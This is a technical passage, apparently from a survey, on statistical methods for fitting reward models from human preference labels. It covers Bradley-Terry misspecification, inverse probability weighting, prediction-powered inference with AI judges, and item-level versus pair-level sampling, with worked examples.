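where Δ is the difference in quality that a careful rater would find, β is the attention that the pair receives, and η is any default leaning, such as a preference for a familiar format. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, Bradley-Terry still holds and the scores are merely rescaled. If β varies from pair to pair, the log-odds generally no longer sum to zero around cycles.

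Under the theory, an even split can also mean either that the responses are equally good or that one is much better in a way raters miss. Preference labels alone cannot distinguish these cases, because a small quality difference Δ with high attention β produces the same votes as a large Δ with a small β. One label contains at most β²/4 of information about Δ, so if attention falls to a tenth, a team needs about a hundred times as many labels to learn the same amount. This is a problem for any rule that treats a near-even split as a sign of an informative pair, because when β = 0 the labels are as unpredictable as coin tosses but contain no information about quality.

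Xing also looked for cycles in an Arena data set, using 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of language models. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise would produce on average (p = 0.008). The misfit is real but small. After allowing for noise, Xing estimates that the best scores lose 0.0013 bits of information per comparison (a fair coin toss carries 1 bit).

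Xing does not treat these cycles as proof of inattention, since pooling votes from different people and prompts can also create cycles. Bakshi and colleagues add that limited attention should make pairs that are hard to tell apart look less decisive, but near-copies look more decisive. Inattention may still matter for other pairs, particularly those with hidden errors, but it does not explain the pattern among near-copies well.

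### Disagreement between raters

Pooling people with different tastes can produce preferences that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit, even if each person follows the model exactly. Suppose half of the raters score A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half are indifferent between all three. Together they prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time. Bradley-Terry would then predict that A beats C 83% of the time, but the pooled figure is 74%, so no single set of scores fits all three pairs exactly.

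Disagreement between raters can't explain every pattern of preferences, though. Anyone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so across a population of such people the three probabilities add up to at most 2. In the worked example they add up to 2.15, so some raters must be inconsistent, perhaps because they judge different pairs by different criteria. If each 0.8 is replaced with 0.7, the sum is 1.95, which disagreement alone can produce, and the ranking still reverses when 90% of the labels go to the pair A and C.

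Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when preferences depend on something the reward model can't observe, such as the rater's identity, and pairs are drawn uniformly, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other responses. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined other ways of drawing pairs in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*. They used comparisons of possible outcomes to train a language model to predict the outcome of a robot's push. When most of the candidate outcomes came from the model's own predictions, the best-fitting order differed from the Borda count order in 107 of 153 conditions.

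Shi and colleagues also calculated the best-fitting probabilities before training. More comparisons brought the trained model closer to those probabilities, but they were still far from the true ones. Changing how the candidates were drawn had little effect on the total misplaced probability, so the dependence on sampling isn't always large. They tested only one simulated task with an automated judge, but the dependence follows from the loss function, which reward models also use.

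### Pairs from the pool or from the future chatbot

If the model is misspecified, a team has to decide which pairs the scores should fit best. The usual choice is the whole pool of candidate pairs. Ye and colleagues, for example, define the target as the parameters that minimise the expected loss over pairs from the language model that wrote the responses. This suits a team that wants to describe preferences among those responses, but is less suited to one that uses the reward model for further training, because the chatbot will soon write different responses.

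Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, want the reward model to be accurate on the current chatbot's responses. They point out that a misspecified reward model's best settings generally differ between the original chatbot's responses and the current one's, so even unlimited labels on the original responses will generally lead to the wrong settings. They correct for this by reweighting the old labels. If the current chatbot is three times as likely as the original to write one response in a pair, and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 2 = 6.

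These ratios become extreme for long responses because each one is the product of the ratios for hundreds of words. A few pairs can then dominate the loss. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raised the ratios to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments, which turns a ratio of a million into a weight of about 1.014. They also changed the penalty that keeps the chatbot near its starting point, so that the penalty measures distance from the most recent stage of training instead.

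On a summarisation task with a small language model, the full method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. The weights may account for little of this gain. In a separate single run, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, adding only the new penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The theoretical case for targeting the current chatbot is sound, but these results are weak evidence that reweighting old labels is a practical way to do it.

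Another approach is to change how the pairs are generated. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) generates responses so that fitting the preference labels also moves the chatbot towards higher true reward. Half of the time, it draws both responses from the current chatbot. The other half, it draws one from a version pushed further in the direction training has taken it so far and one from a version pulled back towards the starting point.

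The mixture cancels a distortion in the logistic loss. Where two scores are already far apart, the logistic curve is flat, so an error in the score gap has little effect on the predicted probability and produces only a small correction. The chatbot's true objective has no such flattening. In the exact version of PILAF, the method draws a pair with score gap d in proportion to

1 / [σ(d) × (1 − σ(d))],

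relative to ordinary sampling from the chatbot. This is the inverse of the curve's slope. A pair with a gap of 2 becomes about 2.4 times as common, relative to a pair with equal scores, as it would be otherwise. PILAF therefore samples more of the lopsided pairs that a rule favouring close calls would skip.

Feng and colleagues tested a simplified version on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a reward model in place of human raters. This version matched the final reward of rival methods with about 40% less labelling and computation. It also reached a higher final reward than ordinary sampling (−9.80 versus −10.16) while staying closer to the starting model.

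PILAF's theory assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, and its simulated raters did. If the reward model can also represent the true scores, training approaches the same limit under every sufficiently varied sampling scheme, and PILAF's advantage is in how quickly and in which directions it does so. How well PILAF performs with inattentive raters or raters with cyclic preferences is an open question.

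### Is any target privileged?

One could object that all of these targets are arbitrary. The pool in ActiveUltraFeedback, for instance, comes from thirty language models and a collection of prompts that the researchers chose. Nothing makes that mixture the correct one, so it may seem odd to call scores biased because they fit another mixture better.

The objection is right that no target is privileged, but validity only requires a team to state its target risk, and it may choose any it likes. Unweighted training on selected pairs also has a target, the mixture of pairs that the selection rule produced. That mixture depends on the budget, the rule and the starting reward model, and teams seldom record it. Two teams could use the same pool and raters but different selection rules, and publish opposite rankings of A and C, each with a narrow confidence interval.

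The intended use usually settles the choice. If a product will only choose between A and C, C should score higher, since raters prefer it 55% of the time. If the product will pick one of all three, A is better by average win rate. A lab deciding whether to release a new chatbot version cares about one pair, the new version against the old. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between two such versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes against other models, converted through Bradley-Terry scores, stayed about 2.5 points off no matter how many votes were collected.

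Further training makes the choice harder because the target changes. The chatbot's future responses depend on the reward model, which depends on the pairs the team chose for fitting it. A team that trains in stages can state a new target at each stage, but a confidence interval from one stage does not apply to the best-fitting scores for the next.

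## Correcting the loss with sampling probabilities and predicted labels

A team can choose informative pairs more often and still estimate the scores that best fit the whole pool, provided it selects pairs at random and records each pair's probability of being chosen. Survey statisticians have done this for decades. If a survey is ten times as likely to contact a farmer as a city dweller, each farmer's answer should count a tenth as much. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson gave the general rule in 1952, which is to divide each sampled value by the probability of sampling it.

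### Inverse probability weighting

Suppose the pool holds n pairs, and let ℓ_k(θ) be the loss on pair k once it has a label. A computer sets ξ_k = 1 with probability π_k, which sends the pair to a rater, and ξ_k = 0 otherwise. The weighted loss is

L_w(θ) = (1/n) × Σ_k (ξ_k / π_k) ℓ_k(θ).

Unlabelled pairs contribute zero, so the team can compute this from the labels it has. The proof that it is unbiased for the pool's loss takes two lines:

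E[ξ_k / π_k] = (π_k × 1 + (1 − π_k) × 0) / π_k = 1,

E[L_w(θ)] = (1/n) × Σ_k E[ξ_k / π_k] ℓ_k(θ) = (1/n) × Σ_k ℓ_k(θ).

The expectation is over the random selection of pairs to label, with the responses and the raters' answers held fixed. The proof doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model. It also doesn't require pairs to be selected independently, so it covers the designs in Davy and colleagues that fix the number of labelled pairs in advance.

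In the previous section, the ranking of responses A, B and C reversed when 90% of the labels compared A with C. If the pool has 1,000 comparisons of each pair, and the lottery selects 5% of the comparisons of A with B, 5% of B with C, and 90% of A with C for labeling, the expected numbers of labels are 50, 50 and 900. Weighting these labels by 20, 20 and 1.11 gives each pair a weighted count of about 1,000. The fitted scores then return to 0.34, 0 and −0.34, and A ranks first again. However, the gap between A and C is estimated less precisely, with a standard error of about 0.14, compared with 0.10 if every comparison had the same one-in-three chance of being labeled.

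*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weights to rank chatbots on a platform that chooses which two models each visitor compares. Its target counts every pair of models equally, so it stays the same when the platform changes how it chooses pairs.

The proof depends on three conditions:

1. The team knows π for every labelled pair.
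2. It fixes π before seeing that pair's label.
3. π is above zero for every pair in the target.

The first condition rules out hand-picked pairs, which have no known probability. It can also fail unnoticed when raters are allowed to skip pairs. If they skip half of the long ones, a long pair's true chance of being labeled is half the recorded one, so long pairs get half the weight they should. The quality check described earlier violates the second condition because it threw out labels that contradicted the reward model. In *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), the sampling probabilities can still depend on the features of the whole pool and on every label collected so far, but not on answers that raters have yet to give.

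### Why weighting can't repair a top-k rule

A rule that labels the k highest-scoring pairs gives those pairs a sampling probability of 1 and all the others a probability of 0. Every labelled pair then has a weight of 1, so weighting doesn't change the loss.

In the earlier pool of 10,000 pairs, the team spent all 1,000 labels on close calls, where raters agreed with the reward model 52% of the time. No formula can recover the agreement rate over the whole pool from these labels alone. Raters might agree with the reward model on 95% of the 8,000 easy pairs or on 60% of them, which would make the overall rate 86.4% or 58.4%, and the labels would look the same either way. Only a correctly specified statistical model could use the labels on close calls to predict agreement on the easy pairs.

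The remedy is to mix in some uniform sampling. With a budget of b labels and a share τ for the uniform part, the new probability is

π_mix = (1 − τ) π + τ b/n.

If τ = 0.5 in the pool of 10,000, each of the top 1,000 pairs has a 0.55 probability of being labelled, and each of the other 9,000 has a probability of 0.05. The expected total is still 1,000 labels, and no weight exceeds 20. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use τ = 0.5 by default when they update the rule during labelling, and tune τ on historical data when they have some. Wang and colleagues set the uniform share to 0.3.

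### Adding predicted labels

Plain weighting uses only the pairs that raters labelled, but an AI judge can cheaply predict labels for the rest. Augmented weighting uses the predictions for every pair and corrects them with the errors seen on the labelled pairs. Survey statisticians knew a version of this as the difference estimator, which Cassel, Särndal and Wretman generalised in 1976. Missing-data researchers later developed a closely related method, augmented inverse propensity weighting.

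*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to machine-learning predictions of unknown quality. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new chatbot to the old one. An AI judge picks the new one in 60% of 100,000 pairs. People label a random 1,000 of these pairs and prefer the new one in 56% of them, while the judge picks it in 61%. The judge overstates the win rate by 5 points on the labelled pairs, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 5 = 55%.

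The width of the confidence interval depends mainly on how much the judge's errors vary. If the judge and the raters disagree on 15% of pairs, the 95% interval is 55% plus or minus 2.4 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give plus or minus 3.1 points, and the developer would need about 1,640 human labels to get an interval as narrow as the corrected one.

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled pairs are a uniform random sample. Zrnic and Candès allow unequal probabilities. Write ℓ_k^f for the loss on pair k with the judge's prediction in place of the rater's label. They minimise

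(1/n) × Σ_k [ ℓ_k^f(θ) + (ξ_k / π_k) (ℓ_k(θ) − ℓ_k^f(θ)) ].

Because ξ_k / π_k averages 1, the two predicted losses cancel in expectation, leaving the pool's true loss. The method gives valid confidence intervals for convex losses under standard smoothness conditions, but the theory assumes that the labelled units are independent, and pairs that share a response violate this assumption. In Zrnic and Candès's experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, the method reduced the number of labels needed by 80% or more in the best cases, compared with classical methods.

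### The corrected label

For the logistic loss, the formula collapses into something simpler. Let d be the score difference, y the rater's label and ŷ the predicted label, which can be any number from 0 to 1. The corrected loss on one pair is

log(1 + exp(d)) − ŷd + (ξ/π) [ (log(1 + exp(d)) − yd) − (log(1 + exp(d)) − ŷd) ].

The two logarithms inside the square brackets cancel, which leaves (ŷ − y)d. Collecting the terms in d gives

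log(1 + exp(d)) − y′d, where y′ = ŷ + (ξ/π)(y − ŷ).

This is the ordinary logistic loss with a corrected label y′ in place of y, so a team can keep its existing training code if the code accepts labels other than 0 and 1. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) uses the same corrected label in logistic regressions for social science, where a language model annotates every document and experts check some of them. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) describes that method as closely related to prediction-powered inference.

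Suppose the judge predicts ŷ = 0.6 and the pair has a one-in-ten chance of a human label, so π = 0.1. If no rater sees the pair, y′ = 0.6. If a rater prefers the first response, y′ = 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.6. If the rater prefers the second, y′ = 0.6 − 10 × 0.6 = −5.4. These values look absurd as labels, but their average is right. If raters prefer the first response 70% of the time, the average is

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (0.7 × 4.6 + 0.3 × (−5.4)) = 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70.

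### What a poor judge costs

The judge's prediction cancels from the average of y′, so a bad prediction doesn't bias the estimate. It makes the estimate noisier. For an average over n independent pairs, Zrnic and Candès give the variance as

(1/n) × { Var(y) + E[ (y − ŷ)² (1/π − 1) ] }.

Larger errors increase the second term, especially when sampling probabilities are low. Suppose a pool has 10,000 pairs, raters prefer the first response in each pair with probability 0.7, and every pair has sampling probability π = 0.1.

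| Judge's prediction for every pair | Estimate without correction | Average corrected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.023 |

Even if the judge is badly wrong, the corrected estimate stays centred on 0.7, but the confidence interval gets wider because it is calculated from the errors observed on labelled pairs. The method is valid as long as the predictions don't depend on which pairs were randomly chosen for labelling or on the labels they are combined with in the correction, and the sample is large enough for the normal approximation.

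The table also shows a limit on how much a good judge can help. A standard error of 0.014 is what 1,000 random human labels would give without a judge. When all the pairs are alike, the only uncertainty is how each rater will answer, and even a judge that gives the exact preference probability can't predict that. Predictions help when pairs differ. If raters prefer the first response 95% of the time in half of the pool and 5% of the time in the other half, a judge that correctly identifies each pair's half lowers the standard error from 0.016 to 0.008. Achieving the same reduction without the judge would take about 2,700 extra labels.

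Using a poor judge can still give a worse estimate than using no judge, so Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply the predicted losses by a number λ. Setting λ = 1 uses the predictions in full, and λ = 0 ignores them. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ even if the predictions are biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also notes. The team can use the data to estimate which λ gives the narrowest interval, and in large samples the result is essentially never worse than using human labels alone. Sargent and colleagues choose a separate λ for each pair of chatbots, since a judge may be reliable on some pairs and not on others. They also show that the platform must keep sampling at random unless the judge is perfect.

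### Robust and balanced sampling

A judge's confidence can also be a poor guide to where its errors are. Most active rules give low probabilities to pairs on which the judge seems confident, so a confident mistake is rarely sampled and gets a large weight when a rater does catch it. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) demonstrates the problem with a post-election survey. The predictor was trained on little data, so its uncertainty estimates were poor, and active sampling estimated a candidate's approval less precisely than uniform sampling did, although coverage stayed at the 90% target.

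They use the data to choose how much uniform sampling to mix with the active rule. They estimate how the size of the judge's errors varies across the pool, compute the variance that each possible mixture would produce, and pick the mixture with the lowest variance. If their estimate of the best mixture is consistent, the result is, in large samples, at least as precise as both the active rule and uniform sampling. They can also guard against mistakes in the error estimates by picking the mixture that does best under the worst plausible mistakes, which moves it closer to uniform. On the survey data, the robust method was more precise than either alternative.

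In *Balanced Active Inference*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) change how the pairs are drawn. Independent draws can by chance include too many or too few pairs with large expected errors. To prevent this, they use a survey technique called the cube method. If the estimated errors in the pool add up to 500, for example, the weighted estimated errors in the labelled sample must add up to about 500. The table gives the widths of their confidence intervals when they labelled a tenth of the data.

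| Data set | Labels only | Predictions, uniform sampling | Predictions, active sampling | Predictions, balanced active sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-election survey | 0.0571 | 0.0426 | 0.0403 | 0.0381 |
| Concrete | 7.12 | 3.94 | 3.74 | 2.64 |
| Superconductor | 3.27 | 1.67 | 1.60 | 1.17 |

Most of the gain comes from the predictions, and active sampling narrows the intervals by only another 4 to 6%. Balancing helps much more on the two data sets with continuous outcomes, but only by about 5% on the survey, whose yes-or-no answers are closest to preference labels. Chen and colleagues estimated averages, but a training loss has to be accurate for many parameter settings at once, so the gains for reward models could be smaller.

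### A loss with no lower bound

If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the corrected loss is convex in the weights, because log(1 + exp(d)) is convex in d and −y′d is linear in d. Training therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global, but the loss may have no minimum.

An ordinary logistic loss never falls below zero, but the corrected loss can. With y′ = 4.6, the loss is 10 − 46 = −36 at d = 10 and −360 at d = 100, and it keeps falling as d increases. With y′ = −5.4, it falls without limit as d becomes more negative. The loss has no lower bound for any pair whose corrected label lies outside the range from 0 to 1. When π is small, this includes nearly every pair a rater labelled.

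Other pairs can offset such a pair. If several pairs have identical features, the model must give them all the same d, and their total loss has a minimum whenever their average y′ is strictly between 0 and 1. Among 1,000 pairs like the one in the example, the average would be about 0.70 with a standard error of 0.05, well inside that range. Among five such pairs, a single human label moves the average to 1.4 or −0.6, and the loss has no minimum. A reward model with few weights and many pairs behaves like the group of 1,000. A large neural network can give every pair a different d, so it can lower the training loss indefinitely by pushing the scores in each labelled pair further apart, which teaches it only which pairs the lottery picked.

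With plain inverse probability weighting, the total loss can't go negative, because the weights are positive and each pair's loss is at least zero. A network can still memorise the heavily weighted pairs, though.

*Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets* (2019) examines a related problem in which the unbiased loss, like the corrected one, contains negative terms. On two image collections, deep networks overfitted when the training loss went below zero, while a linear model on one of the collections performed reasonably well. *A Generalized Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes* (2023) attributes the same failure to the lack of an upper limit on the cross-entropy loss, of which the logistic loss is a special case, and adds a penalty when an estimated loss becomes negative. The survey *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*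 (2026) describes another remedy, which is to take the absolute value of each part of the loss that could go negative. This introduces a bias that disappears as the amount of data grows.

Those repairs work on averages over many examples, so clipping each corrected label to the range from 0 to 1 would be a mistake. In the example, 4.6 would become 1 and −5.4 would become 0, and the average would be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.61 instead of 0.70, an error that more data would not remove. A safer choice is to freeze the network and train only its final layer, with a small penalty on large weights, so that the loss stays convex and has a minimum.

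### Normalising, trimming and cross-fitting

Large weights cause trouble even without a flexible network, and teams have several ways to tame them.

Normalised weights, which survey statisticians associate with Jaroslav Hájek, divide by their total instead of the number of pairs in the pool. Suppose a pool has 1,000 pairs with π = 0.1, and the judge's predictions are all 0.1 too low. The lottery should pick about 100 pairs but picks 120. The unnormalised correction is 120 × 10 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.12, which is too large. Dividing by the total weight of 1,200 gives 0.10. Normalising introduces a small bias because the divisor is now random, but the bias shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Wang and colleagues found that normalising greatly reduced the variance in their setting, where the team samples single items and a pair's weight is the product of its two item weights.

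With plain inverse probability weighting, normalising the weights doesn't change the trained reward model, because multiplying the whole loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. It does change the loss value that the team reports. If the loss includes predicted labels, normalising can also change the trained model, because it rescales only the correction.

Trimming has two meanings, and Wang and colleagues use it to mean mixing uniform sampling into the active rule before any labels arrive. With a budget of one label for every ten pairs and a uniform share of 0.3, every pair has at least a 0.03 probability of being labeled, so no weight exceeds 1/0.03, or about 33. The mixing causes no bias as long as the weights are computed from the mixed probabilities, but it uses part of the budget on pairs that the active rule scores as uninformative.

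Other teams cap the weights after labelling, which does cause bias. A pair with π = 0.01 should have a weight of 100. A cap of 20 gives such pairs a fifth of their proper influence and so changes the target. With augmented weighting, the cap leaves four-fifths of the judge's average error on those pairs uncorrected, so capping does less harm when the judge is good. The flattened weights that Ackermann and colleagues used are a more extreme version of the same trade-off.

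Cross-fitting prevents bias when the judge learns from the human labels. Suppose a team fine-tunes its judge until it reproduces every label. The observed errors y − ŷ are all zero, so the correction vanishes and the judge's mistakes on the rest of the pool go uncorrected. To avoid this, the team splits the pool into, say, five parts and predicts the labels in each part with a judge trained on the other four. Each judge trains on only four-fifths of the labels, so the predictions are a little less accurate, which reduces precision but causes no bias. A simple split into one part for training the judge and another for the correction takes less compute but wastes more labels. An off-the-shelf judge needs neither method, unless the team used the labels to tune its prompt.

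### Accepting some bias on purpose

Unbiased corrections can be too noisy when human labels are very scarce. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derived a lower limit on the noise in the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the parameters, for training methods that include Bradley-Terry reward models. With m human labels, the variance of any unbiased gradient in the family they studied is at least S/m, no matter how many AI labels are added. S is the part of the variation in the human-label gradient that the AI judge's gradient can't explain.

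Frankel and colleagues get below it by correcting only part of the judge's bias. Let B be the size of the bias in the judge's gradient, and let a be the share of it that they correct. With unlimited AI labels, the mean squared error is smallest at

a = B² / (B² + S/m).

If S = 1, m = 100 and B = 0.05, the best share a is 0.2, and the mean squared error falls from 0.010 to 0.002. If B is 0.3, the best share is 0.9 and the error falls only slightly. In practice B is unknown, so the method adjusts a during training using estimates from the human labels.

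Partial correction may give a better reward model, but the error bars are no longer guaranteed to be valid. In the formula for a single parameter, the remaining bias is largest when B equals √(S/m), where it equals the standard error of the partly corrected estimate. A nominal 95% interval that ignored this bias would then contain the true value only about 83% of the time.

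## Labels on single responses and labels on pairs

Item-level sampling randomly selects items to label and uses every pair among them in the loss, while pair-level sampling randomly selects the pairs themselves. Both give unbiased losses with the right weights, so the choice between them rests on cost and precision, which depend on what each human label describes. A few labels that each describe one item, such as an income or a blood test result, yield many labelled pairs, but a preference label describes two responses and so covers only one pair.

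### One human label per item

Wang and colleagues give the fullest theory of active labelling for pairwise losses, and they assume item labels. Each of n items has features X_i, which the team can see, and a label Y_i, which it has to pay for. The items are independent draws from one population. In their ranking example, a model scores each item as θ·X_i, a weighted sum of its features, and the loss on two items is

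ℓ(θ; Z_i, Z_j) = log(1 + exp(−s_ij θ·(X_i − X_j))).

Here Z_i combines the features and label of item i, and s_ij is 1 if Y_i is larger than Y_j and −1 if it is smaller. This is the logistic loss of a reward model, except that the two items' labels determine the winner instead of a rater's comparison.

The computer sends item i for labelling with probability π_i, independently of the other items, and records ξ_i = 1 if it does. The team can compute the true loss on a pair only if both items have labels, which happens with probability π_i π_j, so the pair's weight is 1/(π_i π_j). If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, both items get labels 2% of the time, and the pair's weight is 50.

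A machine-learning model also predicts a label for every item. Write Ẑ_i for the features of item i together with its predicted label. The active loss is

L(θ) = 2/(n(n−1)) × Σ_{i<j} { ℓ(θ; Ẑ_i, Ẑ_j) + (ξ_i ξ_j / (π_i π_j)) [ℓ(θ; Z_i, Z_j) − ℓ(θ; Ẑ_i, Ẑ_j)] }.

This is augmented weighting with a product in place of a single probability. The draws for the two items are independent, so the weight still averages 1 and the active loss is unbiased.

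Good sampling probabilities depend on the unknown target θ*, the minimiser of the expected loss, so the procedure has a pilot stage and an active stage:

1. The team labels a small sample and fits a pilot estimate of θ.
2. For the labelled items, it calculates how much the gradient of the loss changes when predicted labels replace the true ones. It trains a second model to predict the size of this change from an item's features.
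3. It gives items with larger predicted changes higher sampling probabilities, scaled so that the expected number of labels equals the budget n_b, and runs the lottery.
4. It minimises the active loss.

The main theorem describes the error of the result. Let g(Z_i) be the first-order projection of the gradient, which is the average gradient over all pairs that contain item i, evaluated at θ*. Let g_μ(Ẑ_i) be the same average computed from predicted labels, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss at θ*. As n grows, the distribution of √n (θ̂ − θ*) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

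4 H⁻¹ Σ H⁻¹,

where Σ is the covariance of

g(Z_i) + [g(Z_i) − g_μ(Ẑ_i)] (ξ_i/π_i − 1).

Each term in this expression corresponds to one item, because the projection already accounts for the overlap between pairs. Suppose there is one parameter, every π_i is 0.1, and g has variance 1. If the average squared gap between g and g_μ is 0.25, then Σ = 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25. Weighting without predictions would give Σ = 10, and the team would have to label about 31% of the items instead of 10% to reduce that to 3.25.

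### The conditions behind the theorem

The theorem requires every sampling probability to be at least some positive constant that stays the same as the pool grows. Wang and colleagues mix in a 0.3 share of uniform sampling, which gives a lower bound of 0.3 n_b/n, where n_b is the budget and n is the pool size. They also describe the budget as far smaller than the pool. If n_b/n tends to zero, so does this bound, and the condition fails. A budget far smaller than the pool is compatible with the theorem only if it stays a fixed fraction of the pool, such as 1%, as the pool grows.

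This gap looks fixable. When the team labels a vanishing fraction of the items, nearly all of the error comes from the random choice of which items to label, and the standard error shrinks like 1/√n_b instead of 1/√n. The part of the error that the projection leaves out shrinks faster, like 1/n_b. A normal limit should therefore still hold with √n_b in place of √n, as long as the labeling budget is large.

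Large weights are a more practical worry. With 800 labels for 80,000 items, the floor is 0.003, so an item's weight can reach 333 and a pair's weight can reach about 111,000. This is why normalising the weights makes so much difference here.

Another condition is that the learned sampling probabilities approach their ideal values at the rate n^(−1/2), uniformly over all items. That is demanding, because flexible methods such as the boosted decision trees in the experiments usually converge more slowly. The proof doesn't need the rate, though. It runs the learned rule and the ideal rule on the same random numbers: each item draws a number between 0 and 1, and each rule labels the item if the number is at most that rule's probability. The two rules disagree only if the number falls between their probabilities. If those probabilities are p and q, the average squared difference between the two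 weighted indicators is

|q − p| / (pq).

For p = 0.10 and q = 0.12 this is about 1.7. Averaged over n items, the difference between the two estimates has a variance of at most a constant times the largest error in the learned probabilities, divided by n. The theorem multiplies the difference by √n, which cancels the division by n and leaves a variance at most proportional to that error. The error therefore only has to tend to zero, however slowly. If the fraction of labelled items also tends to zero, the error has to become small relative to the probabilities themselves.

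The argument assumes that the learned rule is fixed before the lottery, so the rule can't be trained on labels from the lottery it controls.

The theorem also requires a non-degenerate gradient, meaning g must vary between items in every direction of θ. This condition normally holds with item labels, because an item with an unusually high label wins against many others. It may fail with preference labels, because the average gradient with one response held fixed is zero if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

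The remaining conditions limit which reward models the theorem could cover. The parameters must lie in a closed and bounded set, which guarantees that the corrected loss has a minimum even when it would otherwise fall without limit. The expected loss must also have a unique minimiser. A neural network trained end to end breaks this condition, because reordering its hidden units changes the parameters without changing any score. A frozen network with a trainable final layer can satisfy it if the team removes any feature that is the same for every response, because such a feature cancels out of every score difference.

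### Savings on census, surgical and news data

Wang and colleagues tested the method mainly on U-statistics that need no training. They compared it with two estimators that use labels on items chosen uniformly at random, a classical one that ignores predictions and one that also uses predictions.

On US census data, they estimated the average absolute difference between two people's incomes. They call this the Gini index, though the usual version also divides by twice the average income. On records from surgical patients, they used each patient's fall in haemoglobin around the start of anaesthesia to estimate the chance that two random patients' falls add up to more than zero, which is the quantity underlying the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. On news articles, they used Kendall's τ to measure how well GPT-3.5's ordering from left-wing to right-wing agreed with human labels. The agreement was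 moderate, at about 0.3 to 0.4.

| Data | Label budgets | Reported saving over the classical estimator | Reported saving over uniform sampling with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 800 to 16,000 | about 60% | not stated |
| Surgical records | 76 to 304 | about 20% | about 10% |
| News articles | 19 to 380 | about 20% | about 10% |

The 90% confidence intervals covered the target close to 90% of the time in all three. However, the pool stayed the same across all 3,000 trials, and the estimate from the full pool served as the true value. The results therefore show only how well the intervals account for error from the lottery, not for variation between pools, which they are also meant to cover.

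In a further test on bicycle rentals, 1,892 actively chosen labels were as good as 2,843 classical ones. The paper reports this as a 50% saving because the classical estimator needs 50% more labels, but the active method uses only a third fewer. If the 60% saving for census incomes follows the same convention, the reduction is about 38%. Most of the gain on bicycle rentals came from the predictions, since 1,892 uniformly chosen labels with predictions were as good as 2,683 classical ones.

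The budgets also exclude the labels used to train the predictors. The surgical experiment used 760 of these, more than twice its largest budget. A hospital that already had 760 labelled records would get the reported benefit. A hospital that had none, and needed 760 training labels plus 304 active ones, would do better to use all 1,064 in the classical estimator, because the 304 active labels are equivalent to fewer than 400 classical ones.

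Another test on the surgical data deliberately used a poor predictor, a linear model. The table gives the number of labels the classical method would need for the same precision, along with the savings the paper reports.

| Labels used | Active sampling with predictions | Uniform sampling with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | 85 (11% saved) | 68 (11% lost) |
| 208 | 241 (15% saved) | 190 (8% lost) |
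| 304 | 362 (19% saved) | 283 (6% lost) |

With uniform sampling, using the poor predictions was worse than using none. Active sampling more than made up for this by labelling the items where the predictions did the most damage. Scaling down the predicted losses, as PPI++ does, would probably have limited the damage under uniform sampling.

The experiment closest to reward modelling is a simulation with the pairwise logistic loss. Items had normally distributed features, and each label was a weighted sum of the features plus normal noise. With a pool of 1,500 items, the active method estimated the weights more accurately at every budget than either human labels alone on uniformly sampled items or an uncorrected mixture of human and predicted labels. The logistic loss doesn't quite match normal noise, but the best-fitting weight vector still points in the true direction and is about 1.2 times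 the true length.

That simulation also used a historical set of 1,500 labelled items, the same size as the pool, for the pilot estimate and the predictions. Wang and colleagues report the simulation's errors but not its coverage, so the paper gives no experimental support for the theorem's confidence intervals for trained weights. None of their experiments trains a reward model on human preferences.

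### When a judgement covers one pair

Labels on 100 single responses yield 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 labelled pairs. If raters label the pairs directly, they have to make 4,950 judgements. At $1 per judgement, that costs $4,950 instead of $100.

Comparisons derived from labels on single items also contain much less information than independent preferences. For example, ordering 100 people by income gives at most 525 bits. The 4,950 comparisons derived from that ordering can't hold more, whereas 4,950 independent preferences can hold up to 4,950 bits. Derived comparisons can never form a cycle, and an error in one item's label affects all 99 pairs that contain the item. The label noise is therefore not independent across pairs, so the error bars need an overlap correction even if the score model is right.

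A team could match the item-level theory by asking raters to score single responses, for example from 1 to 5. But the reward model would then learn which response gets the higher rating, which may differ from the one people choose when they see both. Coarse scales also produce many ties. If two responses have the same rating, s_ij is zero and the loss is log 2 for every θ, so the pair contributes no gradient.

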